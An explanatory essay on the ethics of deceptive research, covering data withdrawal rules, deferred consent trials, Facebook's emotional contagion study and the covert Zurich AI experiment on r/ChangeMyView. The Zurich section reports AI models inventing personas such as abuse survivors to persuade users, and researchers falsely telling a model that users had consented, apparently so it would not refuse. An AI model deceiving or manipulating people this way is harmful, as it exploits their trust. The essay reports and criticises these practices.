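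This is a serious problem for anyone who wants people to endorse a changed preference. Suppose a participant in the chatbot study rated the plan to close the city center at 3 out of 7 before the conversation and at 5 afterwards. The political scientist shows him the 5 and asks whether he stands by it. He says yes and talks sensibly about air quality, but he might have done the same if she had shown him a 5 he never gave. His reasons may be good ones for closing the center, but they are poor evidence of why he changed his mind, or even that he did. If he gives the same answer a week later, his preference is stable, but it could still be the result of manipulation.

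Hindsight endorsement can still have value despite choice blindness. Wu's participants explained their choices before they learned about the swaps. A participant who knows that the chatbot had instructions to persuade him, and who can see both of his ratings, is in a better position to judge. The political scientist should therefore show him the recorded 3 as well as the 5, and ask whether he approves of the influence before she asks him to defend his new opinion. She would also need a comparison group to find out whether he approves only because the influence worked.

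### A question whose answer carries weight

The psychologist who gave the false quiz score can learn much more if she asks about the lie itself. She could ask, "Do you object to our telling you that you scored in the bottom fifth?" and, separately, "Are you glad you took part?" A student can answer yes to both. She should also ask what he objects to, because a complaint about the lie requires a different remedy from a complaint about the shabby room.

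The participant's answer should be anonymous, at least to the researcher. If he fills in a form while she waits, she can tell whose it is. An online form solves this if it doesn't record his name. If she wants to compare his answers over time, he can use a code that only he knows.

Waiting a few days also helps. By then the student is no longer relieved to have learned that his score was false, and he has had time to notice whether he still doubts his ability. But some participants will not reply, and those who do will have forgotten some of the study. The researcher can reduce these problems by asking everyone a short question on the day and again a week later, and by calculating how the result would change if all the missing participants objected. A delay does not help if she spends it persuading people, as Milgram's mailing shows.

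Someone other than the psychologist should ask the questions, preferably someone with no stake in the study. They could first describe the deception neutrally and ask for the student's opinion, then show him the psychologist's reasons and ask again. If many students object at first but approve after reading her reasons, the ethics committee can read the same reasons and decide whether they are good enough to justify the change of opinion. The committee's office could also send out the questionnaire itself. The committee would then hear from students who went home annoyed but never complained, and it could check whether its forecasts had been right.

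## Letting participants withdraw their data

A student who objects to the false quiz score may be able to stop the psychologist from using his results. Whether he has a right to this depends on whose rules she works under.

### Who grants the right

The American Psychological Association has the firmest rule. Standard 8.07(c), reproduced by Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, requires psychologists to explain a deception no later than the end of data collection and "permit participants to withdraw their data". It makes no exception for withdrawals that would spoil the results. Under APA's *2002 Ethics Code* (2002), ignorance of a standard is no defense, and the standards bind all members and student affiliates, but not an economist who runs the same study.

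APA's draft revision of its *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024) keeps participants' right to withdraw their data and requires researchers to explain the deception no later than "immediately after data collection". The draft received more than 2,650 comments, and in August 2025 the Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that a task force was revising it.

The ethics board described in Carleton University's *My research requires the use of deception* requires researchers to explicitly offer participants the chance to withdraw their data after revealing the deception. Researchers also use a separate form on which participants consent to the use of their data. If a psychologist allowed withdrawal without mentioning it, few participants would think to ask.

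Canada gives participants a broader but weaker right to withdraw their data. Under Article 3.1 of the Government of Canada's policy, anyone who withdraws consent may also request the withdrawal of their data. Article 3.7B applies this to studies with altered consent "whenever possible, practicable and appropriate". Researchers must offer the option even to participants who have raised no concerns. But an ethics board may approve a study without it if the researcher convinces the board that, for example, withdrawals could skew the results enough to invalidate the study. The researcher must then protect participants' identities and give the board's contact details to anyone who contests the limit.

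American federal law does not give participants a right to withdraw their data. Of the five conditions for altering consent in the eCFR, the government's online text of current regulations, only the one about "additional pertinent information" concerns the time after the study. Researchers must normally tell participants that they may stop at any time without penalty, but stopping does not withdraw the data they have already provided. In guidance from 2010, HHS interpreted its regulations as letting investigators keep and analyze that data, even if it identifies the person, as long as the analysis is within the approved plan. Investigators may also choose to delete data on request, except in clinical trials regulated by the Food and Drug Administration, where the data must stay in the database.

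The HHS guidance covers withdrawal from any kind of study. A participant who learns that he was deceived has a better claim to withdraw his data than one who lost interest, because he agreed to take part on the basis of false information. In the United States, however, whether that claim is recognized depends on the psychologists' code, the university or the committee.

### Deadlines, codes and payment

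The psychologist can delete the student's puzzle times only if she can find them. She could store the results under numbers, keep a separate list that matches numbers to names, and destroy the list after two weeks. Until then, she can delete his row if he writes to ask, but afterwards neither of them can tell which row is his.

The Canadian policy therefore advises researchers to debrief participants before merging the data or removing identifying details. The APA's deadline for debriefing can fall after that point. Suppose the psychologist runs sessions from September to April, removes the names each week, and emails everyone in April to explain the deception. She has met the deadline, but her participants can no longer withdraw their data.

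Protecting participants' privacy can conflict with letting them withdraw their data. One way to qualify for the American exemption for benign interventions is to record nothing that readily identifies participants, which protects them from exposure but makes later withdrawal impossible. Online researchers can reduce this conflict by debriefing participants before they submit their answers, so that anyone who objects can decide not to submit. Researchers can also give each participant a random code to send back anonymously if they change their mind a few days later.

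Publication also limits withdrawal. Researchers in Canada must tell participants that withdrawing results is impractical, if not impossible, once they are published. The psychologist could recalculate an average without the student's times, but she can't take back the article or any copies of the data that other researchers have downloaded.

Participants should not lose money by withdrawing. Under the Canadian policy, someone who was promised a lump sum keeps all of it, and someone paid in installments is paid in proportion to their participation. The Panel on Research Ethics' *TCPS 2 Interpretations* (2021) applies the same rule to students who take part for course credit, and treats it as coercion to withhold the promised credit from those who withdraw.

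### What withdrawal gives back

According to Northern Illinois University's *Guidelines for Research Involving Deception*, the offer to withdraw data "compensates for lack of prospective informed consent" by giving participants control afterward. Whether the offer makes up for the missing consent depends on what the researchers did to them.

People who give informed consent decide what researchers may do to them and what researchers may do with the resulting information. Withdrawal restores only the decision about the information, but in some studies almost nothing else is at stake. The Canadian policy describes researchers who collect discarded hair from barber shops, without asking the customers, to measure toxins in a community. The customers lose no time and form no false beliefs. If the researchers could trace a customer's hair and threw it away at his request, he would be in almost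 the same position as if he had refused at the start.

In the quiz study, withdrawal undoes much less, because the lost time, the distress and any lasting self-doubt remain. At most, it prevents the further wrong of using the participant for research he rejects. That can matter a lot to someone who behaved badly in an obedience experiment and does not want to appear in it even as a number. But withdrawal does not make up for the missing consent, and a committee should not treat the option to delete data afterwards as a reason to approve a more upsetting deception.

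### How many people withdraw

Published withdrawal rates for deceptive studies are scarce. In the choice-blindness experiment with swapped AI responses, Wu debriefed all 50 participants in writing and none asked to withdraw their data. The stakes were low, however, and with so few participants the true withdrawal rate could still be as high as about 6 percent.

Emergency medicine provides larger numbers. When patients can't consent and there is no time to ask their relatives, researchers sometimes enroll them first and ask for consent later, a practice called deferred consent. Opinions of it differ widely, according to Fitzpatrick, Wood and Shepherd (2022) in *Trials using deferred consent in the emergency setting*. Guinchard, Warpelin‐Decrausaz and colleagues (2020), in *Informed consent in critically ill adults participating to a randomized trial*, compared refusals in their own Swiss trial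 with those in six others. Vestager, Hansen and colleagues (2024), in *Alternative consent methods used in the multinational, pragmatic, randomised clinical trial SafeBoosC-III*, give figures for a trial of brain monitoring in extremely premature infants. The table shows some of these results, with percentages calculated from the counts.

| Trial | What happened after enrollment | Refused or withdrew |
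|---|---|---|
| Brain monitoring in adults, Switzerland | Relative or patient had to consent | 27 of 402 (6.7%) |
| Treatment of seizures, France | Patient had to consent in writing | 47 of 203 (23.2%) |
| Cooling after seizures, France | Patient had to consent in writing | 2 of 270 (0.7%) |
| Temperature control after cardiac arrest, France | Researchers informed relatives | 3 of 548 (0.5%) |
| Three seizure drugs, United States | Relatives had to consent in writing | 0 of 400 |
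| Brain monitoring in infants, several countries | Parents had to consent | 18 of 504 (3.6%) |

Guinchard and colleagues found that refusals were much rarer where researchers only had to inform relatives, who could then object. This is plausible, because a person who does nothing stays in such a trial but drops out of one that needs a signature. But the consent procedure can't fully explain the difference, because the two French seizure trials had very similar procedures, yet one lost 23 percent of its patients and the other less than 1 percent.

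The Swiss figure also understates how often people refused when asked. The ethics committee let the researchers keep data from 134 patients without a consent form, mostly because the patient had died early or doctors had withdrawn life support. Of the 145 patients who recovered and answered for themselves, 13 (9 percent) refused.

In the infant trial, parents who had consented beforehand withdrew in only 3 of 1,082 cases. These parents had already agreed once, since those who refused beforehand never entered the trial. With deferred consent, unwilling parents found out after their child was already enrolled. The low withdrawal rate among parents who consented beforehand therefore does not show that asking late makes parents less willing.

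Some refusals also depend on whether researchers ask again. One couple in the infant trial refused after a doctor on duty handed them the form in the intensive care unit. Five days later, an investigator explained the study in detail away from the ward, and they agreed. They said the information had changed their minds, and it may well have. But if a student wanted his data deleted, a psychologist who spent five days trying to change his mind would be putting pressure on him.

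Most people accept deferred consent when the risk is low. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research* reports an Australian study in which 95.6 percent said they would have agreed if asked beforehand. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* found that 81.3 percent of respondents in a cardiac arrest trial had a positive attitude to deferred or waived consent, while 9.4 percent (only three people) disagreed with it.

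These trials are an imperfect guide to deceptive research because nobody lied to the patients, the treatment might have helped them, and a frightened relative often had to answer on their behalf. A lie could make refusals more common, but the trivial stakes of most psychology experiments should make them rarer. The trials do show that a low withdrawal rate is weak evidence of what participants want if they had to take the initiative to withdraw. Carleton's form provides better evidence because it requires each participant to choose.

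### How withdrawals distort results

Suppose the political scientist runs a larger version of her study, in which 500 people talk to the chatbot that argues for closing the city center. Their support rises by an average of 0.50 points on a seven-point scale. After the debriefing, 25 of them withdraw their data.

If those 25 people did not change their minds at all, the remaining 475 account for the whole increase of 250 points, and the measured effect rises to 0.53. If the 25 each moved by 1.5 points, their withdrawal removes 37.5 points, and the measured effect falls to 0.45. In general, if a share *w* withdraws, the true average shift is *m* and the average shift of those who leave is *l*, the measured effect is (*m* − *wl*) / (1 − *w*). The measured effect is correct only if the people who leave moved as much on average as everyone else.

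The fall to 0.45 is more worrying because the people whose minds the chatbot changed most may be the angriest when they find out. If they withdraw, the chatbot looks less persuasive than it was. People who talked to the neutral chatbot have less reason to withdraw, so withdrawals can also make the two randomly assigned groups less comparable.

Medical researchers have seen this kind of distortion. In the Swiss trial, all the patients lost through refusals were survivors, which raised the death rate among those who remained. Swiss law required the researchers to destroy the data of everyone who refused, so they could not check how those patients differed from the rest. Guinchard and colleagues also cite a Dutch intensive-care study in which an effect disappeared when the researchers excluded patients without deferred consent.

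The political scientist can at least report how many people withdrew from each group and calculate how far the missing data could change her result. If the remaining 475 people moved by 0.50 on average, and each missing person could have moved by up to six points in either direction, the true average is between 0.18 and 0.78. This range is wide but excludes zero, so she can still conclude that the chatbot persuaded people on average.

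She would have a weak case for asking a Canadian board to forbid withdrawals if only 5 percent of participants withdrew, and a stronger one if more did. If 23 percent withdrew, as in the French trial, and they had moved by 1.5 points, the remaining data would show an effect of 0.20 instead of the true 0.50. But a board that forbade withdrawals for that reason would be taking away the right to withdraw because so many participants wanted to use it.

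### Deleting a conversation with an AI

The nearest counterpart to withdrawing data from a study is deleting a conversation with an AI assistant. Suppose a user learns that an assistant steered him towards supporting the closure of the city center. Deleting the chat can keep the company from reading or using it in future, provided the company erases its own copy and not just the entry in his history.

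Deleting a conversation does not undo training that has already happened. Training a model on conversations makes small changes to a very large number of its internal values, and the effects of one conversation are mixed with those of all the others. Unlike the psychologist, the developer has no row of data to remove. It could retrain the model without a user's conversation, but it is unlikely to do this for one person. If he had rated the assistant's answers, his ratings would raise the same problem, and Wu notes that the standard process for training on human preferences has no mechanism for correcting them afterwards.

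Deleting the chat doesn't change his opinion back either. He still supports the closure, and he may have repeated the argument to his neighbors. He has also lost the best evidence for judging later whether the assistant gave him good reasons or left out the ones on the other side.

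## Experiments on people who were not asked or told

People can withdraw their data only if they know they were in a study. In some experiments, researchers neither ask people beforehand nor tell them afterwards. Participants who find out may learn it from the news.

### When researchers may skip the debriefing

*Deceiving Without Debriefing* (2013) reads the American rules as permitting deception without a debriefing, as long as the deception is necessary and justified and the study meets the other requirements. Radford University, UNC and Oregon State all accept skipping the debriefing when learning the truth would cause harm. Researchers also skip debriefings because participants might warn later participants, or because they can't reach the people they studied.

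Roseanna Sommers and Franklin Miller examined these reasons and concluded that current practice is too permissive. They would let researchers omit debriefing only if it is impracticable, the deception is innocuous, and no reasonable person would object to having been involved. The Canadian study of dropped wallets could meet all three conditions, because the passer-by has walked on, has lost a minute at most, and has little reason to object.

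This rule treats distress differently from the universities' guidance. Expecting the truth to upset participants is a reason to keep quiet at Radford, but a reason not to under Sommers and Miller's rule, because a deception that would badly upset people if they knew about it is probably not innocuous. The risk of participants warning each other is easier to deal with, since the researcher can usually wait until the last session before telling anyone.

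Suppose an economist wants to measure discrimination in hiring. She sends 2,000 employers two applications each, from invented people with equal qualifications but names that suggest different ethnic backgrounds, and counts the invitations to interview. She can't ask for consent first, because employers who knew about the study would take care to treat both applicants alike. But she has an email address for every employer, so debriefing is practicable, and Sommers and Miller's rule requires it.

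Her study may not meet the other two conditions either. If each employer spends five minutes on the fictitious applications, that adds up to about 167 hours, and some employers may hold interview slots that real applicants could have had. An employer could reasonably object to the wasted time, though an objection based only on the fear that the study might expose his discrimination would be weak. Desposato's survey suggests that a sizable minority would rather not be in a study of this kind.

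The economist might answer that a debriefing would do harm because employers would feel accused. She can largely avoid this by telling them, truthfully, that one pair of applications proves very little about a single employer. A more serious worry is that a debriefing might also make employers suspicious of real applicants with similar names. This would harm the people her research is supposed to help, and Sommers and Miller's three conditions don't account for it, so the rule may be too strict here.

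### Facebook's altered news feeds

In June 2014, Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock published an experiment on whether emotions spread through a social network. It ran for one week in January 2012 without users' knowledge, according to Discover's *Facebook Experiments on Users Faces Blowback*. Skepchick's *Facebook's Unethical Research Project* reports that it involved 689,000 users.

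Facebook showed some of these users fewer positive posts than usual, and others fewer negative ones. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more positive words and slightly fewer negative words in their own posts. Those who saw fewer positive posts changed in the opposite direction. This result was not obvious beforehand. Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed consent in social media research* (2014) mentions the rival idea that other people's happy posts make us feel worse because our own lives seem dull in comparison.

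An experiment this large can detect tiny effects. Even a comparison between two groups of 100,000 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.013 standard deviations, which is too small for anyone to notice in their own mood. So the effect on the average user may well have been trivial. But an average over hundreds of thousands of people doesn't show how the experiment affected a user who was already depressed that week, and researchers who never contact their participants can't check on them.

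The researchers claimed that users had given informed consent by agreeing to Facebook's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. In the passage Skepchick quotes, the policy lists "troubleshooting, data analysis, testing, research and service improvement" among the uses of people's data. The Petrie-Flom Center finds that this falls well short of the Common Rule, because informed consent requires information about the particular study. The policy is also about the use of data, so users who accept it have perhaps agreed to let Facebook study what they do, but not to let it change what they see to find out how they will feel.

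The review of the study was just as thin. *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* reproduces an email to Matt Pearce from Susan Fiske, the editor who handled the paper, in which she said she had been concerned about the ethics too. She wrote that the researchers had told her their university's committee had approved the study on the grounds that Facebook filters news feeds all the time. The committee, at Cornell University, had treated the results as a pre-existing dataset. On that view, it had to consider only what the researchers did with the data, and Facebook was responsible for the manipulation. Critics complained that no outside body had properly reviewed the part of the study that affected people.

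The journal then published an expression of concern. Its editor-in-chief, Verma (2014), wrote that the Common Rule did not prevent the researchers from using Facebook's data, and that the editors had considered the paper appropriate to publish. But he was concerned that Facebook might have collected the data in ways "not fully consistent" with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Facebook later admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*.

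Debriefing participants would have been unusually easy for Facebook, because it knew whose feeds it had changed and could have put a notice at the top of each one. The study therefore fails Sommers and Miller's first condition, even if it was harmless.

### Objecting to a test of two acceptable policies

The ethicist Michelle Meyer defended the experiment in July 2014. Some people were calling for the journal to retract the paper at the time, according to Relias Media's *Special Report*. Meyer pointed out that Facebook has to select posts somehow. If it had decided on a hunch to show everyone fewer gloomy posts, few people would have called this an experiment on human beings, although it would have affected many more users and taught nobody anything. Meyer also feared that, because of the outrage, companies would keep experimenting but stop publishing the results.

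According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, people seem to accept either of two unobjectionable policies if everyone gets it, but object to an experiment that compares the two when neither is known to be better. For example, a hospital could use a poster or a text message to remind staff to wash their hands. Many people would accept the poster, and many would accept the message, but some of them would object if the hospital assigned wards at random to find out which works better. Companies call a random comparison of two versions of a product an A/B test, and Meyer calls the inconsistency in people's reactions the A/B illusion.

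Meyer and colleagues tested possible reasons for this. Some people seem to think that a policy needs consent if it applies to half a population but not if it applies to everyone. Others dislike controlled experiments as such, or assume that experts already know what works and don't need to test it. Each of these contributed to the objections, but none fully explained them.

The finding is disputed. Mazar and colleagues repeated one of the original studies and found the same aversion to experiments, but did not find it consistently in six further studies with altered scenarios. They concluded that it was neither generalizable nor robust. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (2023) that this conclusion goes far beyond the evidence. The new studies differed from the originals in several ways. For instance, participants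 had to rate several hospitals on six scales each, instead of judging a single doctor's decision, and may have stopped paying attention. Some of the scales still showed the aversion. Bas and colleagues are right that nobody can tell from these studies which change mattered. It is safest to assume that the aversion is real in some situations and that nobody knows how common it is.

Meyer's argument applies only to experiments that compare policies that would each be acceptable on their own. It is debatable whether Facebook's experiment meets this condition, because many users might object if the company announced that it would permanently hide some of their friends' good news. The argument is also about whether to run a test, so it does not justify a company keeping quiet about the test afterwards.

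### Covert AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich secretly used AI language models to write replies there.

The researchers described their method in an anonymous draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). They randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, another model read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments and guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which the models could use in their replies. In the third, a model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote replies in the forum's style.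 The system produced 16 candidate replies to each post, and a model acting as judge chose one in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winning reply after a random delay of at least ten minutes. According to the draft, a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content.

Posters awarded deltas to 18 percent of the personalized replies, 17 percent of the generic ones and 9 percent of those in the forum's style, compared with 3 percent of human replies. The researchers profiled hundreds of people to personalize replies, with no detectable gain in persuasion over the generic ones.

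The models' instructions, quoted in Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, ruled out "lying about facts and real events" but allowed them to make up a persona and past experiences. The models did this often. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments written in the voices of a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man who criticized Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent of the comments that were later released claimed some kind of identity.

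Willison objects that these inventions spoil the comparison with human debaters. A person who sticks to the truth rarely has the perfect anecdote for every argument, so the results may show only that being free to make up a life story makes a debater more persuasive.

The researchers also falsely told one of their own models that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", presumably because they expected that it might otherwise refuse. The claim appears in their instructions for profiling, which are reproduced in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

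Reports differ on how many comments the accounts posted. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783, while Jaidka and Ahmed counted 1,532 in the public archive. They mention 34 accounts in the experiment but found only 33 in the archive, so the missing account may explain part of the difference. Comments deleted before the moderators compiled the archive could explain the rest. The draft's figure, 1,061, is lower because it is the number of posts the accounts replied to, and because the researchers wrote the draft while the experiment was still running.

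The choice of total also affects how persuasive the AI looks. The Decoder reports 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or just under 8 percent. The draft calculates its rates from only 478 of the 1,061 posts, because it excludes the more than half that were later deleted.

### The committee's advice and the reaction

The ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the plan in April 2024, as one of four studies in a project on using AI to reduce political polarization. According to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning as ethics committee moves to stricter review* (2025), the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

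The researchers finished collecting data before they told the participants anything, and they broke the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments. The draft states that the university's committee approved the study, but the university explained that the committee's opinions are recommendations without legal force. According to The Decoder, the moderators also complained that the researchers had added the personalized replies without asking for another review.

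On March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended, the researchers told the moderators about it. The moderators informed the forum on April 26. They also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes the university's reply that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because the project yielded important insights and "the risks (e.g. trauma etc.) are minimal". The university had given the lead researcher a formal warning.

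Many researchers disagreed with the university. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands, and the company banned the accounts. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*). Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* asks why, in that case, Reddit didn't ban the accounts until the moderators complained.

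The researchers at first defended the study as important enough to justify breaking the rules. They then apologized, permanently stopped using the data and decided not to publish. This in effect withdrew every participant's data without asking any of them.

The university later told Swissinfo that the researchers alone were responsible, because the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before starting the study. This account is hard to reconcile with the formal warning and the university's earlier defense of the project. The university promised a detailed investigation but does not appear to have published the outcome.

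### Minimal risk to whom?

The university's mention of trauma suggests that it was considering harm to individual readers, and most of them probably suffered little. Someone who posted an opinion about teachers' pay received a competent counterargument. People on Reddit also regularly meet liars and bots, so a committee could say that the experiment added little to their everyday risks. Cornell's committee had reasoned similarly about Facebook's filtering.

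That comparison is weaker for r/ChangeMyView, because its members had rules and volunteer moderators to keep such things out. A researcher who breaks those rules can't use the dangers of the rest of the internet as the standard for acceptable risk. The invented stories were also a problem. The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst points out in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people don't share traumatic events in everyday life, and says the AI's pose as a trauma therapist would probably have disqualified the study from the low-risk category. A rape survivor who confided in such an account could have been badly hurt on learning it was an AI.

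The community's main complaint, however, concerned harm beyond injury to individual readers. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab asked whether people would still trust that they were not debating with bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, quoted in *A case for ethical and transparent research experiments*, said the experiment also wronged the groups that the AI impersonated and the wider research community. These harms could occur even if no reader was traumatized, so the university could have been right about the risk to individuals and still have misjudged the study.

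Nobody surveyed the people who received AI replies, so it is not known how many objected. The moderators' announcement drew about 1,500 comments, but only from people who felt strongly enough to write one. Recipients who stayed silent were not necessarily content, a point McCambridge and colleagues stressed about students who had not read their web-based debriefing.

### Which step would have caught the problem

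Psychologists usually have to guess how participants will react to a deception, or ask a consultation panel. On r/ChangeMyView, objections should have been easy to predict, because the subreddit already had a published rule against undisclosed AI comments. The researchers knew the rule and decided that their topic justified breaking it.

The researchers argued that the study would have been unfeasible if they had disclosed the AI. This is plausible for the people whose opinions they wanted to change, but they could have told the moderators without spoiling the experiment. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the moderators were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They would probably have refused this study, but that does not make asking impracticable. Hurst compares the moderators to a school administration, whose permission researchers need before they study the pupils.

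The researchers also had less harmful ways to study persuasion. OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. That method can't show whether a live poster would change their mind, but the researchers could have recruited volunteers and told them that some replies might come from an AI.

A committee might still have missed the invented identities. Hurst admits she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or a victim of abuse. She would have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let participants opt out. But if the researchers had already written the instruction allowing the models to make up personas, a committee that asked for the models' instructions would have read it. In studies with AI, these instructions are as important as the script for a human actor, and a committee should see them again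 whenever they change.

A debriefing could not have prevented any of this, and the one participants got was poor. They learned of the experiment from a general announcement, 40 days after the moderators did. Someone who had changed her mind partly because of a survivor's story needed to know that this story was false.

The Zurich committee noticed the problem a year before the public did. It advised the researchers to follow the platform's rules, and following them would have stopped the experiment in the form it took. But the advice was not binding, and nobody seems to have checked whether the researchers followed it. An American committee could have withheld approval, at least from research under the Common Rule.

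The committee said in April 2025 that it would review studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities before experiments. The University of Zurich's *Wegleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), the committee's guidance from that September, requires researchers to explain a deception to participants immediately after collecting the data. If they collected data covertly, they also need participants' written consent to use it. But the guidance does not mention online communities. When one application covers several studies, the researchers themselves must check whether a change of plan needs a new review.

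## Whether later approval can justify an influence

Participants in a covert study can still consent to the use of their data, as the Zurich committee now requires, because the researchers have not used it yet. But the deception has already happened, so it is too late to consent to that. Participants can only give their opinion of it, and it isn't obvious what that opinion changes.

Later approval might make an influence permissible, as an owner's permission makes taking something borrowing rather than stealing. Or it might only be evidence that the influence served the person's interests or values, as a patient's recovery is evidence that a treatment worked. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, draws the same distinction for hypothetical consent, which is consent that a person would have given under other conditions. For example, someone who asks "What would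 Jesus do?" may take the answer as excellent evidence of what is right without believing that Jesus's doing it would make it right.

### Glad of the result, wronged by the act

Suppose a prankster throws a stranger's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) points out that the owner can be glad of how things turned out and still demand payment for the soaked belongings. The philosopher Donald VanDeVeer imagined a gang that knocks out a traveler, who therefore misses a plane that later explodes. The traveler's relief is very good evidence that missing the flight was in their interest, but it does not mean the gang was entitled to hit the traveler.

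Researchers don't depend on luck in this way, but they face the same problem. If the psychologist who gives false quiz scores knows that students nearly always find the experience instructive and thank her for it, she has good evidence that the study benefits them. But she has still decided for each student whether he or she will take part in a study that involves a lie.

Um thinks a debriefing can't repair this, because deception is irreversible. Once the student knows the truth, he can understand the lie, forgive it or put up with it, but he can no longer decline. Forgiving the psychologist would be generous, and he would be entitled to refuse. An apology doesn't help much either, since she planned it along with the lie and would presumably do the same again. Clarke rejects "after the fact consent" to the use of data for a similar reason.

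Um also argues that a participant who doesn't mind may still have been wronged. A person with very little self-respect may believe they have no rights, but other people can still violate their rights. Baumrind's complaint that Milgram exploited his volunteers' trust is similar, because the exploitation she describes happened before any of them filled in his questionnaire. Their later gladness is relevant to her worry about lasting harm, but it doesn't refute her complaint about trust.

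### Whether deceived people have consented already

This objection assumes that the student's original agreement was not valid consent because the psychologist lied to him. Philosophers and courts mostly share that assumption, but the public does not. In *Commonsense Consent* (2020), Sommers asked Americans to read short stories in which someone agrees to something because of a lie, and then rate from 0 to 100 how far the person had consented. In one story, a patient who would refuse an ankle operation if he had to pay for it agrees after the surgeon falsely tells him his insurance will cover it. The average rating was 67. In another, a researcher lies about the purpose of a study, and the average rating from 51 people was 73.

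People disapproved of lies even when they rated consent highly. In a story about a man who lies about being single to get a woman to sleep with him, the average rating was 77 for consent and 85 for the wrongness of what he did. Consent ratings also depended on the lie, and the average fell to 49 when a man lied about having HIV and infected his partner. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (Sommers, 2023) examines one possible explanation, that a lie seems to defeat consent when it concerns the essence of what someone agreed to. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2021) found that ordinary people judge consent by whether someone was capable of making an autonomous decision, not by whether they actually made one.

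If the public is right, the student consented when he signed the form, and his consent doesn't depend on what he says after the debriefing. The psychologist would still be accountable for the lie. But popular opinion can't settle what consent requires, and these results also make later approval harder to interpret. Sommers warns that deceived people may fail to complain because they mistakenly think they have given up their rights. A student who says he doesn't mind may mean only that he thinks he has no right to object because he signed the form.

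### Consent that comes late

Chwang argues that people can consent to something after it has happened. He thinks critics confuse consent with gratitude. You can consent to eat at a friend's favorite restaurant while wishing you were at your own, and a traveler can be grateful for what a gang did and still take the gang to court. For Chwang, consenting means not minding, in the practical sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and people can do that before or after the event. A graduate student once cited an unpublished draft of Chwang's paper and only then asked permission. Chwang had not wanted the draft cited, but he didn't mind and said so, which seems to leave no grounds for complaint against the student.

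An obvious difficulty is that the person may die before giving an opinion. VanDeVeer thought it odd that the rightness of an act should depend on whether lightning strikes that person afterwards. Chwang replies that we can judge acts either by what actually happens or by what the person acting could reasonably expect, as long as we apply the same standard to earlier and later consent. If we excuse a surgeon who reasonably but wrongly believed that a patient had agreed to an operation, we should also excuse someone who reasonably expected later consent that never came.

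This is a good reply, but it means the debriefing does little to justify the deception. Chwang accepts that if we judge by expectations, the justified expectation of consent makes the deception permissible, and the consent itself contributes nothing. Whether the psychologist may lie to the student would then depend only on whether he is expected to object, which is settled before he sits down. If we judge by what actually happens, she can't know whether she may tell the lie until he has learned of it and answered, so an ethics committee could not use that rule to approve anything.

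A harder case is a man who has sex with a woman despite her refusal because he is sure she won't mind afterwards. Chwang accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that this is rape, and answers that sex needs special rules under which a refusal outweighs consent given at another time. But that rule seems to apply much more widely. If a student declines to join a study, the psychologist may not secretly enroll him on the grounds that students like him usually approve afterwards. Later consent can end a complaint, as it did for the graduate student, but it does not show that the other person was entitled to go ahead.

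### People nobody could ask

Expected approval has a better claim to justify an influence when the person can't decide at the time. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972), in a passage Chwang quotes, describes a parent's restrictions on a child as "a wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" that the restrictions were wise. Dworkin calls this future-oriented consent, meaning what the child will come to welcome. A four-year-old can't give informed consent to learning to read, or to a ban on playing near the road. The approval expected from the child as an adult therefore limits what parents may do, and rules out restrictions that serve only the parents' convenience.

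Enoch examines a similar case, in which an unconscious patient needs a blood transfusion and would agree to it if she were awake. Some philosophers think her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification for the transfusion. She would agree because she wants to live, so they think her wish to live justifies it. Enoch replies that the doctor doesn't need to know why she would agree. She might want to see her children grow up or to finish a philosophy paper, but only the fact that she would agree matters to the doctor.

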